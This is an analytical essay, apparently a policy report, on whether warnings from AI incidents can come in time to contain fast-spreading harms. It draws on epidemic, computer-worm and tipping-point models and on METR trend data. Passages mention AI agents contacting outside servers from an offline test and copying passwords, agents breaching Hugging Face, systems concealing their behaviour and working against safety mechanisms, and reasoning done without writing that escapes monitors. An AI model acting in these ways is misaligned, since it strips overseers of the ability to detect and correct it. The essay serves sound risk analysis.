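# Can early warning from incidents contain fast-moving AI risks?

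## What it takes for an incident to warn in time

Early warning, in the debate on AI safety, is the idea that a serious but survivable failure of an AI system will come before any catastrophe, and that people will notice it and act on it in time. The catastrophes in question include very large cyberattacks, pandemics engineered with an AI system's help, and AI systems that their operators can no longer stop or correct. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) reports that some researchers expect strict and costly rules to become politically possible only after harmful incidents or near misses. If they are right, preventing a catastrophe depends heavily on whether such an incident happens early enough and people respond quickly enough.

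### From the first sign to a measure that works

A warning works only if an observable sign occurs and somebody notices it, interprets it correctly and reports it to a person with the authority to act. That person then has to decide on a measure, and the measure has to take effect and be strong enough to contain the harm as it stands by then.

Suppose an AI agent (a system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a browser or a code terminal, to reach a goal) starts contacting outside servers during a test that should have kept it offline. This shows up as a few lines in a log, which nobody may read. An engineer who does read them may mistake the problem for a configuration bug. If she understands it, she may lack the authority to stop an expensive test, or her manager may want another week of evidence. Even if the test is shut down, the agent may already have copied passwords to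 machines that the shutdown doesn't reach.

If seven links each hold 90% of the time, independently of one another, the whole chain holds slightly less than half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Real links are not independent, since a large and frightening sign helps at every step, so the figure only illustrates how quickly modest doubts about each link add up. Emergency planners already divide the work along similar lines. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes four successive phases in China's Emergency Response Law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. A Chinese standards committee has adopted a framework of this type for AI emergencies.

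Three durations measure the chain. The detection lag is the time from the first observable sign of a problem to its recognition by someone able to act. The reaction lag runs from that recognition to the moment a countermeasure takes effect. The response window is the time between the first observable sign and the point after which the available measures no longer contain the harm. Containment means stopping the spread of a harm while those measures still suffice. A warning comes in time if

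detection lag + reaction lag < response window.

A kitchen fire illustrates all of this (the times are invented). Oil in a pan starts to smoke at 18:00. A small child sees it at 18:01 but doesn't recognize the danger. Her father smells it at 18:03, understands, and needs another minute to turn off the gas and put a lid on the pan. The detection lag is three minutes, because the child could not have dealt with the fire, and the reaction lag is one minute. If the flames would have reached the cupboards at 18:06, the response window was six minutes and he had two to spare. If he had stayed in the garden until 18:07, the lid would have been useless, although the fire brigade might still have saved the building. The response window therefore depends on both the hazard and the measure, and measures that stay effective for longer tend to take longer to arrive.

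The father also knows roughly how long he has, because people have seen many pan fires. Nobody has comparable experience with an AI system slipping out of its operator's control. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, has tried to mark the point at which people can no longer reverse the situation. IST's *Q&A* (2026) on its framework describes five levels of severity and places that point between levels 3 and 4. At level 3, several signs converge but intervention still works. At level 4, the system may be concealing what it does and working against its own safety mechanisms. This is a sensible place to draw the line, but observation is least reliable there, because a system that conceals its behaviour well may look like one at a much lower level.

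AI incidents also differ from a kitchen fire, where the smoke and the disaster come from the same fire. People often treat an AI incident as evidence about a different, larger one that has not happened yet. Containing the first incident takes the company and its victims hours or days. Preventing the larger one requires new safeguards or laws, which take months or years to put in place, and they must be ready before a more capable system repeats the failure on a scale that nobody can contain. A quick response to the first incident therefore doesn't ensure that the larger one will be prevented.

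### Incidents, near misses, warning shots and fire alarms

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit its operator had set. A near miss is an event that could easily have become a harmful incident but did not. Big Technology's commentary *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe To Happen?* (2026) relays a report of a near miss in which armed US troops came close to boarding a Chinese ship, with military aircraft already in the air, before the military realised it was acting on a chatbot's inaccurate output and called off the operation.

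A warning shot is an incident short of catastrophe that people widely notice and take as evidence of a larger danger. Whether an incident qualifies therefore depends partly on the audience, since a breach that alarms a safety researcher may look to an investor like a bug that the company has since fixed. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), from a research group that studies the history of technology for lessons about AI, collects half a dozen overlapping terms and notes that people use them inconsistently. One definition it quotes reserves "warning shot" for a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of an even worse one by raising concern. By that definition, AI has not yet produced a warning shot, and the first would itself be a global catastrophe.

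AI Impacts, following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, defines a "fire alarm" as something that creates "common knowledge that action is now due and socially acceptable". Everyone knows this and knows that the others know it too, so nobody has to fear looking foolish by acting first. A fire alarm in this sense doesn't require any harm, so a sufficiently clear test result could be one.

In the history that AI Impacts lists, some of which it says it checked only lightly, people's reactions to events do not always match the harm done. The cloning of Dolly the sheep, which became public in 1997, hurt no one. AI Impacts still counts it among the events behind the European Union's de facto moratorium on genetically modified organisms, though it rates the cloning's relevance to that issue as low. An alarm about AI could likewise lead people to restrict something it has little bearing on.

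In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called recent hacks by AI agents "early warning shots" (The Indian Express, *Google Deepmind's Hassabis calls AI hacks 'early warning shots'*). The best known is the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. Hassabis argued that the incidents were not that major because the systems were not yet that powerful, and that this could change in the next year or the couple of years after it. He was in effect estimating how long there is to respond to the larger danger, and his estimate is short by the standards of legislation.

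### What makes a risk systemic, and what can move fast

Many AI failures stay where they began. If a chatbot gives one person bad advice about a medicine, the harm may be serious, but it ends with that person. A systemic risk is a risk that harm spreads through connected systems. Mengesha gives the example of a cyber disruption that compromises the biosafety protocols of research laboratories, and finds that AI companies' safety policies, which sort hazards into separate categories, have no explicit triggers for such a case. A shared component can also make a failure widespread, even if the systems that use it aren't connected. If thousands of firms run the same model, they all have the same flaw at the same time.

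*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes urgency in its scheme for setting priorities. Urgency rises with how often a harm occurs, how fast similar harms can replicate and spread, and how little time remains to intervene effectively. For urgent harms whose individual effects are fairly local, it recommends rapid response to contain the spread. It also has a category for safeguards before deployment, which are the only option when people cannot react within the time available.

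Growth in AI capability, in the number of running copies or in adoption can shorten the window, and so can publishing a model's weights.

Growth in capability has received the most study. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examine what happens if AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems. They cite Anthropic's own figures, which show that AI systems did 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with people supervising only from a distance, up from 1% in March. The paper's central estimates imply that if AI systems came to do all such work, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. If a law then took a year to pass, AI would advance in that time as much as it would in a decade at today's pace. These estimates rest on limited data and assume that no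 other bottleneck appears. One possible bottleneck is the computing power that experiments need, and the researchers call the evidence on it mixed.

Copies of an AI system can multiply faster than its capability improves, because starting another copy takes only spare computing power. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems reach expert level at roughly present running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

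Adoption depends on users' decisions, and some users are criminals. Big Technology describes a hacking group that used models from Anthropic, SpaceX and Moonshot AI against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America. A company that runs a model on its own computers can close an account when it detects such use. It loses that option when it publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, because nobody can recall the copies. The response window for withdrawing a model therefore ends on the day its weights are published, even if no sign of trouble has appeared by then.

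AI can speed up defence too, so none of this settles the matter. Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence could keep pace with each other in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity. They offer biology as a counterexample. AI might speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, distribute it and give it to one recipient after another. Even in cybersecurity, it looks doubtful that defence will keep pace. Big Technology reported that in autumn 2026 security professionals spoke of a "Black October" because AI was finding software vulnerabilities faster than many could patch them. Installing a patch, like giving a vaccine, often depends on people, even if finding the flaw is purely digital work.

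### Who relies on a warning

Several established approaches to AI policy work only if the inequality holds. One is iterative deployment, which OpenAI has long defended. A developer releases a series of AI systems to the public and uses experience with each one to correct the next. This works as long as the failures of each release are survivable and are discovered before the next release.

Policies with capability thresholds call for stronger safeguards before harm occurs, but only once tests show that a model can do certain dangerous things. Mengesha lists Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical gates and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels as examples. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) presents such "if-then commitments" as a way to partly avoid having to predict AI progress, and describes a related "monitor-and-adapt" style of planning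 that has shaped Dutch flood protection and financial supervision. It also notes that AI capabilities can emerge abruptly. A capability may be absent in one round of tests and well beyond the threshold in the next, without the gradual rise that gives warning of a river flood.

The same dependence appears in economic policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests tying labour-market measures to observable job losses and wage effects, and acknowledges that this assumes disruption will unfold over years, leaving time to observe and react.

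*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the AI race as a game and predicts that a "Chernobyl moment" would change little unless it altered what the racers stand to gain or lose. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves open whether warning shots will come but argues that nobody is ready to take full advantage of them. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare in advance because progress during an intelligence explosion would be too fast for normal policymaking.

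The proposed remedies change different terms of the inequality. According to Rai (2026), in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has called for faster reporting of AI incidents, which would cut the detection lag for governments. Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and public agencies file in advance what they would do in specified scenarios, which would cut the reaction lag. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, argues for lengthening the window by slowing the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. In a passage that The Indian Express quotes in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says "even an extra year or two" would be useful.

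### Responding at all, and responding in time

Whether people respond to a warning is a separate question from whether they respond soon enough, and a fast warning does not guarantee either. The American and Japanese public alert systems, IPAWS and J-Alert, send disaster warnings rapidly, but *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026) notes that they often fail to get people to protect themselves in time.

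Amodei, by contrast, writes in another essay that existing measures are not enough but "have felt like all that was possible", and that in the last few months the evidence of AI's power and risks has become undeniable. So evidence did move at least one influential person. But he also says that passing laws can take time while AI advances very quickly, which leaves open whether evidence can prompt action in time.

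The theoretical worries divide in the same way. If *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is right about the incentives, competing companies would keep racing even with ten years' warning, and the likely remedy is to change payoffs and liability. The problem that Chan and colleagues describe would remain even if every government wanted to act, and its likely remedy is plans that officials can activate at once.

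The two questions are connected in one respect, because anyone who wants to react faster has to act on weaker evidence and will therefore raise more false alarms. Mengesha observes that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed dangers let harm accumulate undetected. A very quick trigger can therefore make people less willing to respond to its warnings.

### What the evidence can show

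Mathematical models can show which combinations of growth and delay allow containment, but the actual rates and delays have to come from observation. Some come from epidemics, computer worms and market crashes, where investigators have dated the first sign and the response. Industrial disasters and slow environmental hazards have longer histories, which show how many years passed before the rules changed. Neither set of cases involves AI, and both over-represent hazards that somebody eventually noticed.

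Experiments and crisis exercises can distinguish unwillingness to act from slowness by varying the incentives while holding the available time fixed, or the reverse. Their participants have little at stake, which limits how far the results apply to a company with billions of dollars invested. AI incident databases contain only what someone detected and chose to report. Researchers can use them to study how long known problems took to surface, but not to directly count the problems that never did.

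The AI agent incidents of 2026 are the most relevant to the question because they involve the systems at issue and the companies that would have to respond. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from the AI companies themselves, as Big Technology says of AI risks and attacks in general. And if Hassabis is right that the agents were not yet very powerful, containing an incident in 2026 is only weak evidence that the same people could contain one a year or two later.

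## Models of spread against response time

When a harm grows at a steady rate, a short calculation shows how long the available measures can still contain it. These methods come from epidemiology, and computer scientists later used them to study programs that copy themselves between machines.

### The containment inequality

Suppose a harm doubles in size every D, where D is a length of time such as a day. Someone able to act recognises it when it has reached size N, which might mean N infected people or N compromised computers. After a further time t it has grown to N × 2^(t/D), because t/D doublings fit into t. The available measures can contain it up to size K. If they take effect after a reaction lag L, they arrive in time only if N × 2^(L/D) ≤ K. Dividing both sides by N and taking the logarithm to base 2 gives

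L ≤ D × log₂(K/N).

The logarithm gives the number of doublings left between recognition and the limit. With N = 100 and K = 100,000, the harm can still grow a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

| Doubling time D | Longest reaction lag that still works | Time gained by noticing at 10 cases instead of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| one week | ten weeks | 3.3 weeks |
| one day | ten days | 3.3 days |
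| 8.5 seconds | 85 seconds | 28 seconds |

The last row is roughly the pace of the Slammer computer worm of 2003. A health ministry can hire and train contact tracers in ten weeks, and in ten days it can at least reassign existing staff. In 85 seconds an engineer barely has time to read the alert, so only an automatic measure installed beforehand could work.

The detection lag doesn't appear in the inequality because later recognition already shows up as a larger N. The right-hand column shows that better detection adds only limited time. Noticing a harm at a tenth of the size adds log₂(10), or about 3.3 doublings, whatever the starting point, and a tenfold increase in K adds the same. Slower growth lengthens the whole response time in proportion, so doubling D turns ten weeks into twenty. On this arithmetic, Amodei's proposal to slow the growth of AI capabilities would give every response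 proportionally more time, while the faster incident reporting that Altman has called for would add a fixed number of doublings. Faster reporting matters most when few doublings remain. If only one is left, noticing the harm at a tenth of the size more than quadruples the time.

Detection also cannot happen before the first case. Growing from one case to 100,000 takes 16.6 doublings, or about five and a half days if cases double every eight hours. An organisation that needs a week to act will therefore act too late to prevent 100,000 cases, even with perfect monitoring.

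K has no single value, because it depends on what "under control" means and which measure is used. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (2026), point out that health officials use the term in different senses. It can mean eliminating a pathogen from a region, making each case infect fewer than one other on average, or keeping severe cases below what hospitals can handle. Isolating patients and tracing their contacts may work while cases are few, but becomes infeasible once there are too many for the available tests or tracers. Mask wearing and limits on gatherings depend less on the size of the outbreak, but they burden everyone. Thompson and colleagues add that officials who want to keep hospital admissions below a threshold must act well before admissions reach it, because people already infected will go on falling ill. In the inequality, this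 delay before a measure shows its effect is part of L.

*Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* simulates a laboratory escape followed by a prepared response of contact tracing, household quarantine and school closures. If each case would otherwise infect fewer than 1.5 others, the probability of an outbreak stays below 10%, and most of the remaining failures happen because nobody detects the escape. With timely detection, containment almost always succeeds, typically after three infections and two traced cases. But the plan also closes 90% of the schools within 30 kilometres for three weeks, and anyone who acts on three cases must be prepared to do the same for a few false alarms.

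### Spread before the first symptom

The inequality assumes that the measures work once they are in place. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) asked when two simple measures, isolating people with symptoms and quarantining their contacts, work.

The model tracks how infectious a person is at each moment after infection. Adding this up over the whole illness gives the basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the average number of people one case infects when everybody is susceptible. An outbreak can grow only if R₀ exceeds one. The generation time, T, is the average interval between a person's infection and the infections he or she causes. Cases double roughly every ln(2) × T / (R₀ − 1). If T is three days, cases double about every two days when R₀ is 2 and about every day when it is 3.

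The model's other central quantity is θ, the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear or comes from people who never develop any. Suppose health workers isolate a fraction ε of patients the moment symptoms appear. Each case then still infects

R₀ × (1 − ε + εθ)

others on average. If isolation is perfect, ε equals 1 and the expression shrinks to R₀ × θ. Perfect isolation stops everything after the first symptom and nothing before it. If the average patient has already infected more than one person by then, every generation of cases is larger than the last, and the outbreak keeps growing however well the hospitals work. Isolation alone can therefore succeed only if R₀ × θ is below one.

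For severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), Fraser and colleagues put R₀ in Hong Kong at 2 to 4 and θ below 11%, so the product stays under 0.44 and effective isolation is enough. Smallpox is more contagious, with an R₀ of 4 to 10 and a θ of up to 20%. At the top of those ranges the product is 2, so containment would also require contact tracing. For pandemic influenza, they estimate that 30% to 50% of transmission is silent, and they predict that the disease would be hard to control even with 90% effective quarantine and contact tracing. They put the R₀ of HIV at no more than about 5, which is not far from that of SARS, but more than 80% of HIV transmission happens before symptoms of AIDS. They conclude that isolation and contact tracing would have done little against the early HIV pandemic.

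Delay raises θ in this model. If patients with symptoms wait two days before anyone isolates them, the infections they cause in those two days count as if the patients had no symptoms. In Hong Kong, delays of two days or more before patients entered hospital persisted throughout the SARS outbreak, although they became shorter. These delays mattered less for SARS because patients shed most virus five to ten days after falling ill. Influenza patients are infectious for only three or four days, so the same delay would use up much of the period in which isolation could help.

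A measure that fails this test may still be useful. If R₀ is 3 and θ is one half, each case still infects 1.5 others even with perfect isolation. By the approximation above, the outbreak then takes four times as long to double, provided the generation time is unchanged. That leaves more time for a stronger but slower measure, such as a vaccine, to arrive.

Fraser and colleagues assume that everyone in a community is equally likely to meet everyone else, and ignore many practical obstacles. Two decades later, Thompson and colleagues call R₀ and θ a useful rule of thumb and name silent transmission as a key reason the COVID-19 virus still circulates while SARS does not.

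For AI, silent spread can only be an analogy, because its values have not been measured. The nearest equivalent is a harm that spreads before its operator would recognise any sign of it. For example, an AI agent might use stolen passwords to break into more machines before a monitoring tool flags the first one. If each compromised machine leads to four more, and half of those break-ins happen before that machine is flagged, R₀ × θ is 2, so cleaning every flagged machine immediately would slow the spread but not stop it.

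The analogy fails in two ways. An AI system that conceals what it does would raise θ, whereas a virus doesn't change its symptoms when a doctor is watching. On the other hand, a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch off every copy at once, which no health authority can do to a virus.

### Quarantine for computer worms

The difference between stopping one carrier and stopping them all is central to the 2003 simulations in *Internet Quarantine*. Moore, Shannon and colleagues asked how fast any defence would have to react to contain a computer worm, a program that spreads across a network by exploiting a security flaw, without needing anyone to open a file. They modelled their standard case on Code-Red, which infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours in July 2001.

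In the simulation, 360,000 vulnerable machines are scattered among the 4.3 billion possible internet addresses of the time. Each infected machine tries ten random addresses per second, and every vulnerable machine it hits becomes infected immediately. Growth is exponential at first, then slows as the worm runs out of new targets, which gives an S-shaped curve. The reaction time includes detecting the infection, informing all the defenders and switching on the block. A defence counts as fully effective if it keeps infections to 1% of vulnerable machines for 24 hours in at least 95 of 100 outbreaks. Moore and colleagues chose 24 hours as the minimum time for skilled people to develop and distribute a cure. They set the 95% condition because a worm that finds a few targets early by luck infects far more machines than the average worm. After four hours with no defence, the average worm had infected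 55% of the vulnerable machines and an unusually lucky one had infected 80%.

"Internet Quarantine" modelled two defences against a computer worm. Blacklisting blocks traffic from each machine known to be infected, so every new infection needs its own entry. Content filtering blocks any traffic that contains the worm's recognisable code, so one description stops all copies. If every machine on the internet took part, blacklisting could contain the worm with a reaction time under 20 minutes, and content filtering could do so with one under two hours.

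Both results follow from the simpler models. At ten tries per second, an infected machine needs about 20 minutes on average to find its next victim. Defenders who blacklist it sooner keep its reproduction number below one, the threshold Fraser and colleagues derived for patients. With content filtering, the containment inequality applies directly. The worm's settings imply a doubling time of about 14 minutes, so growth from one machine to 3,600, or 1% of the total, takes 11.8 doublings, or 2.7 hours. The simulated limit of two hours is somewhat shorter, as expected, because its rule also counts outbreaks that happen to spread faster than average.

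When a worm made 100 tries per second, defenders had to start blacklisting within three minutes, or content filtering within 18 minutes, to limit infections to 10% of machines. At 1,000 tries per second, a rate the researchers regard as realistic, even content filtering had to start within two minutes. The researchers conclude that detection and reaction must be automatic, since software makers typically need days to produce and test a patch.

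These results assume that everybody takes part. Moore and colleagues also modeled partial participation, placing the machines on a map of the internet as it was on the day Code-Red spread, with more than 11,000 separately run networks. When three quarters of the customer networks had filters at their borders and the reaction time was two hours, the standard worm still infected over a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept infections below 5%, because most traffic passes through those providers.

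Even near-complete coverage failed to contain a faster worm. Filters at the top 100 providers blocked 99.7% of the paths between networks. Even if the filters reacted in under a second, a worm making 100 tries per second reached at least 18% of the vulnerable machines within a day, because it kept spreading along the 0.3% of paths that remained open.

The simulation treats a worm's behaviour as fixed, and its network is more than twenty years out of date, but one finding carries over to AI: speed can't make up for gaps in coverage when the harm grows fast enough. Closing the accounts of individual criminals who misuse an AI model resembles blacklisting, and withdrawing the model from the company's servers resembles content filtering. Neither measure affects copies that someone else runs. If several companies offer similar models and one responds very quickly, criminals can still use the others,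 so the effective response time is closer to that of the slowest important participant.

### Signs before the first case

Every calculation so far starts from a harm that already exists. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for earlier signs, while a system still appears healthy. They study tipping points, thresholds at which a small further change shifts a system into a different state, as when a clear lake turns murky or an overfished population collapses.

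*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes the main candidate signal, critical slowing down. A ball nudged in a steep bowl quickly rolls back to the middle. As the bowl becomes shallower, the ball takes longer to return and may still be off-centre when the next nudge comes. A system near a tipping point also recovers more slowly from disturbances, often long before its average state shows any change.

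A simple model shows what to measure. Let y be the distance of the system from its resting state, and let a random shock of typical size σ arrive at regular intervals:

next y = a × y + shock.

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a disturbance that survives until the next shock. It also equals the autocorrelation, the correlation between one measurement and the next. The variance of y is σ² / (1 − a²), so as recovery slows, a approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit. If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples even though the shocks are no larger. When Scheffer and colleagues simulated a harvested population, heavier harvesting raised the autocorrelation from 0.76 to 0.90 and made the typical fluctuation almost six times as large.

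Experiments with lasers and nerve cells have confirmed the effect. Scheffer and colleagues also cite an analysis that found rising autocorrelation before eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, and recordings in which the variance of brain activity rose minutes before an epileptic seizure. If AI risks showed similar warning signs, nobody would need to wait for an incident to detect them.

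There are good reasons to doubt that early-warning signals will precede fast-moving AI risks. The main signal is that a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a threshold, and this appears only if the system drifts there gradually. Scheffer and colleagues note that a rare extreme event can push a system over the threshold from a safe distance without any slowing beforehand, and that early-warning signals cannot reveal a shift caused by a fast and permanent change in outside conditions. Detecting the slowing requires observing many recoveries, and detecting a rise in autocorrelation may take a long series of measurements. If conditions cross the threshold after only a few recoveries, there are too few measurements to detect it. The release of a much more capable AI model is a fast and permanent change in outside conditions for everyone who has to defend against its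 misuse.

The historical successes are also weaker evidence than they look, because researchers usually test the signals on systems they already know collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, examined the effect of this selection. They simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. They held all conditions constant, so there was no approaching tipping point to detect. Given enough time, 266 of the simulated populations still collapsed by chance. Before collapsing, many of these showed a markedly stronger upward trend in variance and autocorrelation than identical populations that had not collapsed.

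The reason is that a healthy population is normally pulled back towards its resting size. One that drifts to the critical size by chance must get there through a quick series of steps in the same direction, which raises both statistics. The signs are real, but they come from a chance collapse already under way and aren't evidence of a slow deterioration. A more demanding method, which fits a specific model of an approaching tipping point to the data, gave no false positives in the 266 cases, though Boettiger and Hastings don't consider it immune to the problem. Experiments with many replicates avoid this problem because the researcher also sees the systems that survived.

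The title of their paper refers to a court case in which a prosecutor confused two probabilities. The chance of seeing a sign before a disaster differs from the chance of a disaster after the sign. In an invented example, 1% of systems are heading for collapse, and a sign appears in 90% of those and 20% of the rest. A collapse then follows only about 4% of the signs. Similarly, someone who finds overlooked warnings in the logs after an AI incident can't tell how well they predict incidents without also checking how often similar entries appeared and nothing happened.

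Later work has narrowed the claims further. In models of animal populations with different life stages, Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found collapses that the usual indicators missed. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signals but have no tipping point. For financial markets, *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* reports no slowing down before crashes. Price variability rose before every known crash the paper examined, but it also rose strongly on seven occasions when no crash followed.

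Tuning an indicator can't eliminate both missed collapses and false alarms. In a companion paper, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings show how to estimate the trade-off between the two for a given set of data, and find that reliable detection can be difficult even under favourable assumptions. A 2026 review, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, recommends treating the signals as a reason to investigate.

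One application to AI might still work despite these objections. A security team close to its limit takes longer to clear its backlog after each surge of newly discovered software flaws, much as the ball takes longer to return in a shallow bowl. Increasing recovery times could therefore be a sign that K is shrinking. This would help against a gradual build-up, but not against a new model that doubled the number of discoveries overnight.

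### What the speed of AI progress implies

Applying the containment inequality to AI requires a doubling time, and the available figures mostly measure capability. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do unaided, publishes the best-known series in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long a human expert takes to do each of a set of tasks, then fits a curve for each AI agent that relates this time to the agent's chance of completing the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in expert time, at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

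In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 109 days on its earlier set of tasks. METR says the new doubling time lies within the uncertainty range of the old one. The estimates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. The new set raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, or about eight weeks of progress at an 89-day doubling time, and lowered the estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 by 35% and 57%.

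Suppose, for illustration, that regulators become alarmed when AI agents can complete two-hour hacking tasks, and that present defences hold until agents can complete sixteen-hour ones. The gap is three doublings, which would take about nine months at the faster rate and eleven at the slower. A company could strengthen its safeguards in that time. A law that takes a year to pass would be about one to three months late, so a modest error in either threshold would change whether it arrived in time.

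Detection takes up part of this time. METR writes that it may not have measurements for some time after a model's release and that it skips some releases. A six-week delay takes up about half of one doubling time. The measurements also cover public models, which the companies that trained them had before release.

A capability horizon is at best a proxy for harm. Doubling the length of task an AI agent can do doesn't necessarily double the number of victims. Even a horizon measured only on hacking tasks, which is closer to one of the dangers in question, would leave out how many copies of the agent are running, how many targets remain unprotected and how quickly criminals adopt the tool. A regulator can use the doubling time of about three months in METR's series to estimate how fast a danger may become possible. An outbreak that then uses the capability has its own doubling time, which could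 be weeks or seconds.

The deadline for withdrawing a dangerous model depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, whose weights stay private. Nobody can recall published weights, so detection and reaction must both fit into that lag, counted from the day a closed model first acquires the dangerous capability.

Researchers can measure this lag by comparing the dates on which the best closed model and the best open-weight model first reach the same score. They can also estimate it from the two models' horizons at a single moment, since the lag is roughly D × log₂ of the ratio between them. If the best open-weight model had a quarter of the best closed model's horizon (again an invented figure), it would be two doublings behind, or six to seven months at METR's two rates. A legislature that needed a year to restrict the closed model would then still be debating when an open-weight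 model matched it.

An average lag is a poor guide to any single capability, because developers choose what to publish. A developer may hold back the weights of a strong model, or release one that is unusually good at biology and mediocre at everything else. The lag also limits only the time available for recall. Patching the software that attackers would target, or screening orders for synthetic DNA, can still work after publication, so these measures are valuable in the months before the lag runs out.

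### Where exponential growth is the wrong model

No quantity doubles forever. In the worm simulations, growth is nearly exponential while few machines are infected, then slows as targets become scarce. Ignoring this saturation usually causes little error, because containment aims to stop a harm while it is still small. Saturation matters for quantities that are already large. For instance, the share of Anthropic's research work that AI systems do under only distant supervision doubled about once a month as it rose from 1% to 26%. Because a share can't exceed 100%, fewer than two doublings remain, and the past rate is a poor guide to how long they will take.

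Bottlenecks can also slow growth. AI research may run short of computing power, which Chan and colleagues consider possible, and an attacker with unlimited copies of a hacking agent may lack people to launder the money. Bottlenecks can slow the response too. If contact tracers or security engineers fall behind, each new case waits longer than the last, so L increases as the harm grows and the fixed L in the inequality is too low.

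Doubling times that become shorter are more worrying, and they would if AI systems accelerated their own development. If the first doubling takes a week and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take six and a half weeks instead of ten. In theory, even an unlimited number of doublings would fit into ten weeks. A planner who estimates D from past data and assumes that it will stay constant overestimates the time available.

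When an outbreak is very small, chance matters more than the average rate of spread. Thompson and colleagues point out that an outbreak can fade out without any intervention, and a lucky worm spreads much faster than a typical one. An organisation that stops a few early incidents may therefore credit its procedures for what was partly luck.

The inequality fails completely when a capability arrives in one step. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a recent example. In a no-CoT ("no chain of thought") test, the model has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had forecast that the time horizon for such tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated that it would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. When they tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, they estimated its horizon at 15 to 40 minutes.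 The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all their tasks, leaving few hard ones to measure it with, but they note that it agrees with the 30 minutes that the UK's AI Security Institute found on mathematics alone. If it is right, progress that the trend projected would take more than three years took about five months.

This capability also affects detection, because overseers who look for dangerous plans in a model's written reasoning will find less there if the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. A response that depends on such monitoring would lose part of its warning system between one model and the next, with no intermediate doublings in which overseers could notice the decline and build a replacement.

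## Arguments about whether an AI warning would be heeded

Time in the containment inequality runs from when somebody recognises a danger, and the inequality assumes that this person then wants to act. Several writers on AI risk doubt that an AI incident would make many people recognise the danger and want to act. Most of these writers are campaigning for action now, which gives them a motive to play down the benefits of waiting, but their arguments still deserve an answer.

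### Smoke that stays arguable

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that no sign will make it socially safe to treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, as imminent until somebody has built it. He cites a 1968 experiment in which people in groups tended to stay put as smoke filled the room. He points out that an alarm bell is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but people leave when it rings because it creates common knowledge that leaving is acceptable.

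He infers that people who think they are waiting for better evidence are really waiting for others to agree with them. Someone who finds a 50% chance of AGI within a certain number of years too uncertain to act on could test this by imagining that everyone else held the same estimate and agreed on what to do about it. If the reluctance disappears, uncertainty about AGI wasn't the cause.

Yudkowsky also argues that the signs will always be open to dispute. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine can play chess without general intelligence, and a sceptic can explain away any later milestone the same way. He adds that experts can't be relied on to see a breakthrough coming. In 1901, two years before he and his brother flew, Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away. In a survey that Yudkowsky cites, AI researchers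 gave machines an even chance of doing every task better than people within 44 years. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the answer was 121 years.

His last argument, the "law of continued failure", is that an institution that ignores a danger it already knows about is probably not competent enough to respond well to the next sign of it.

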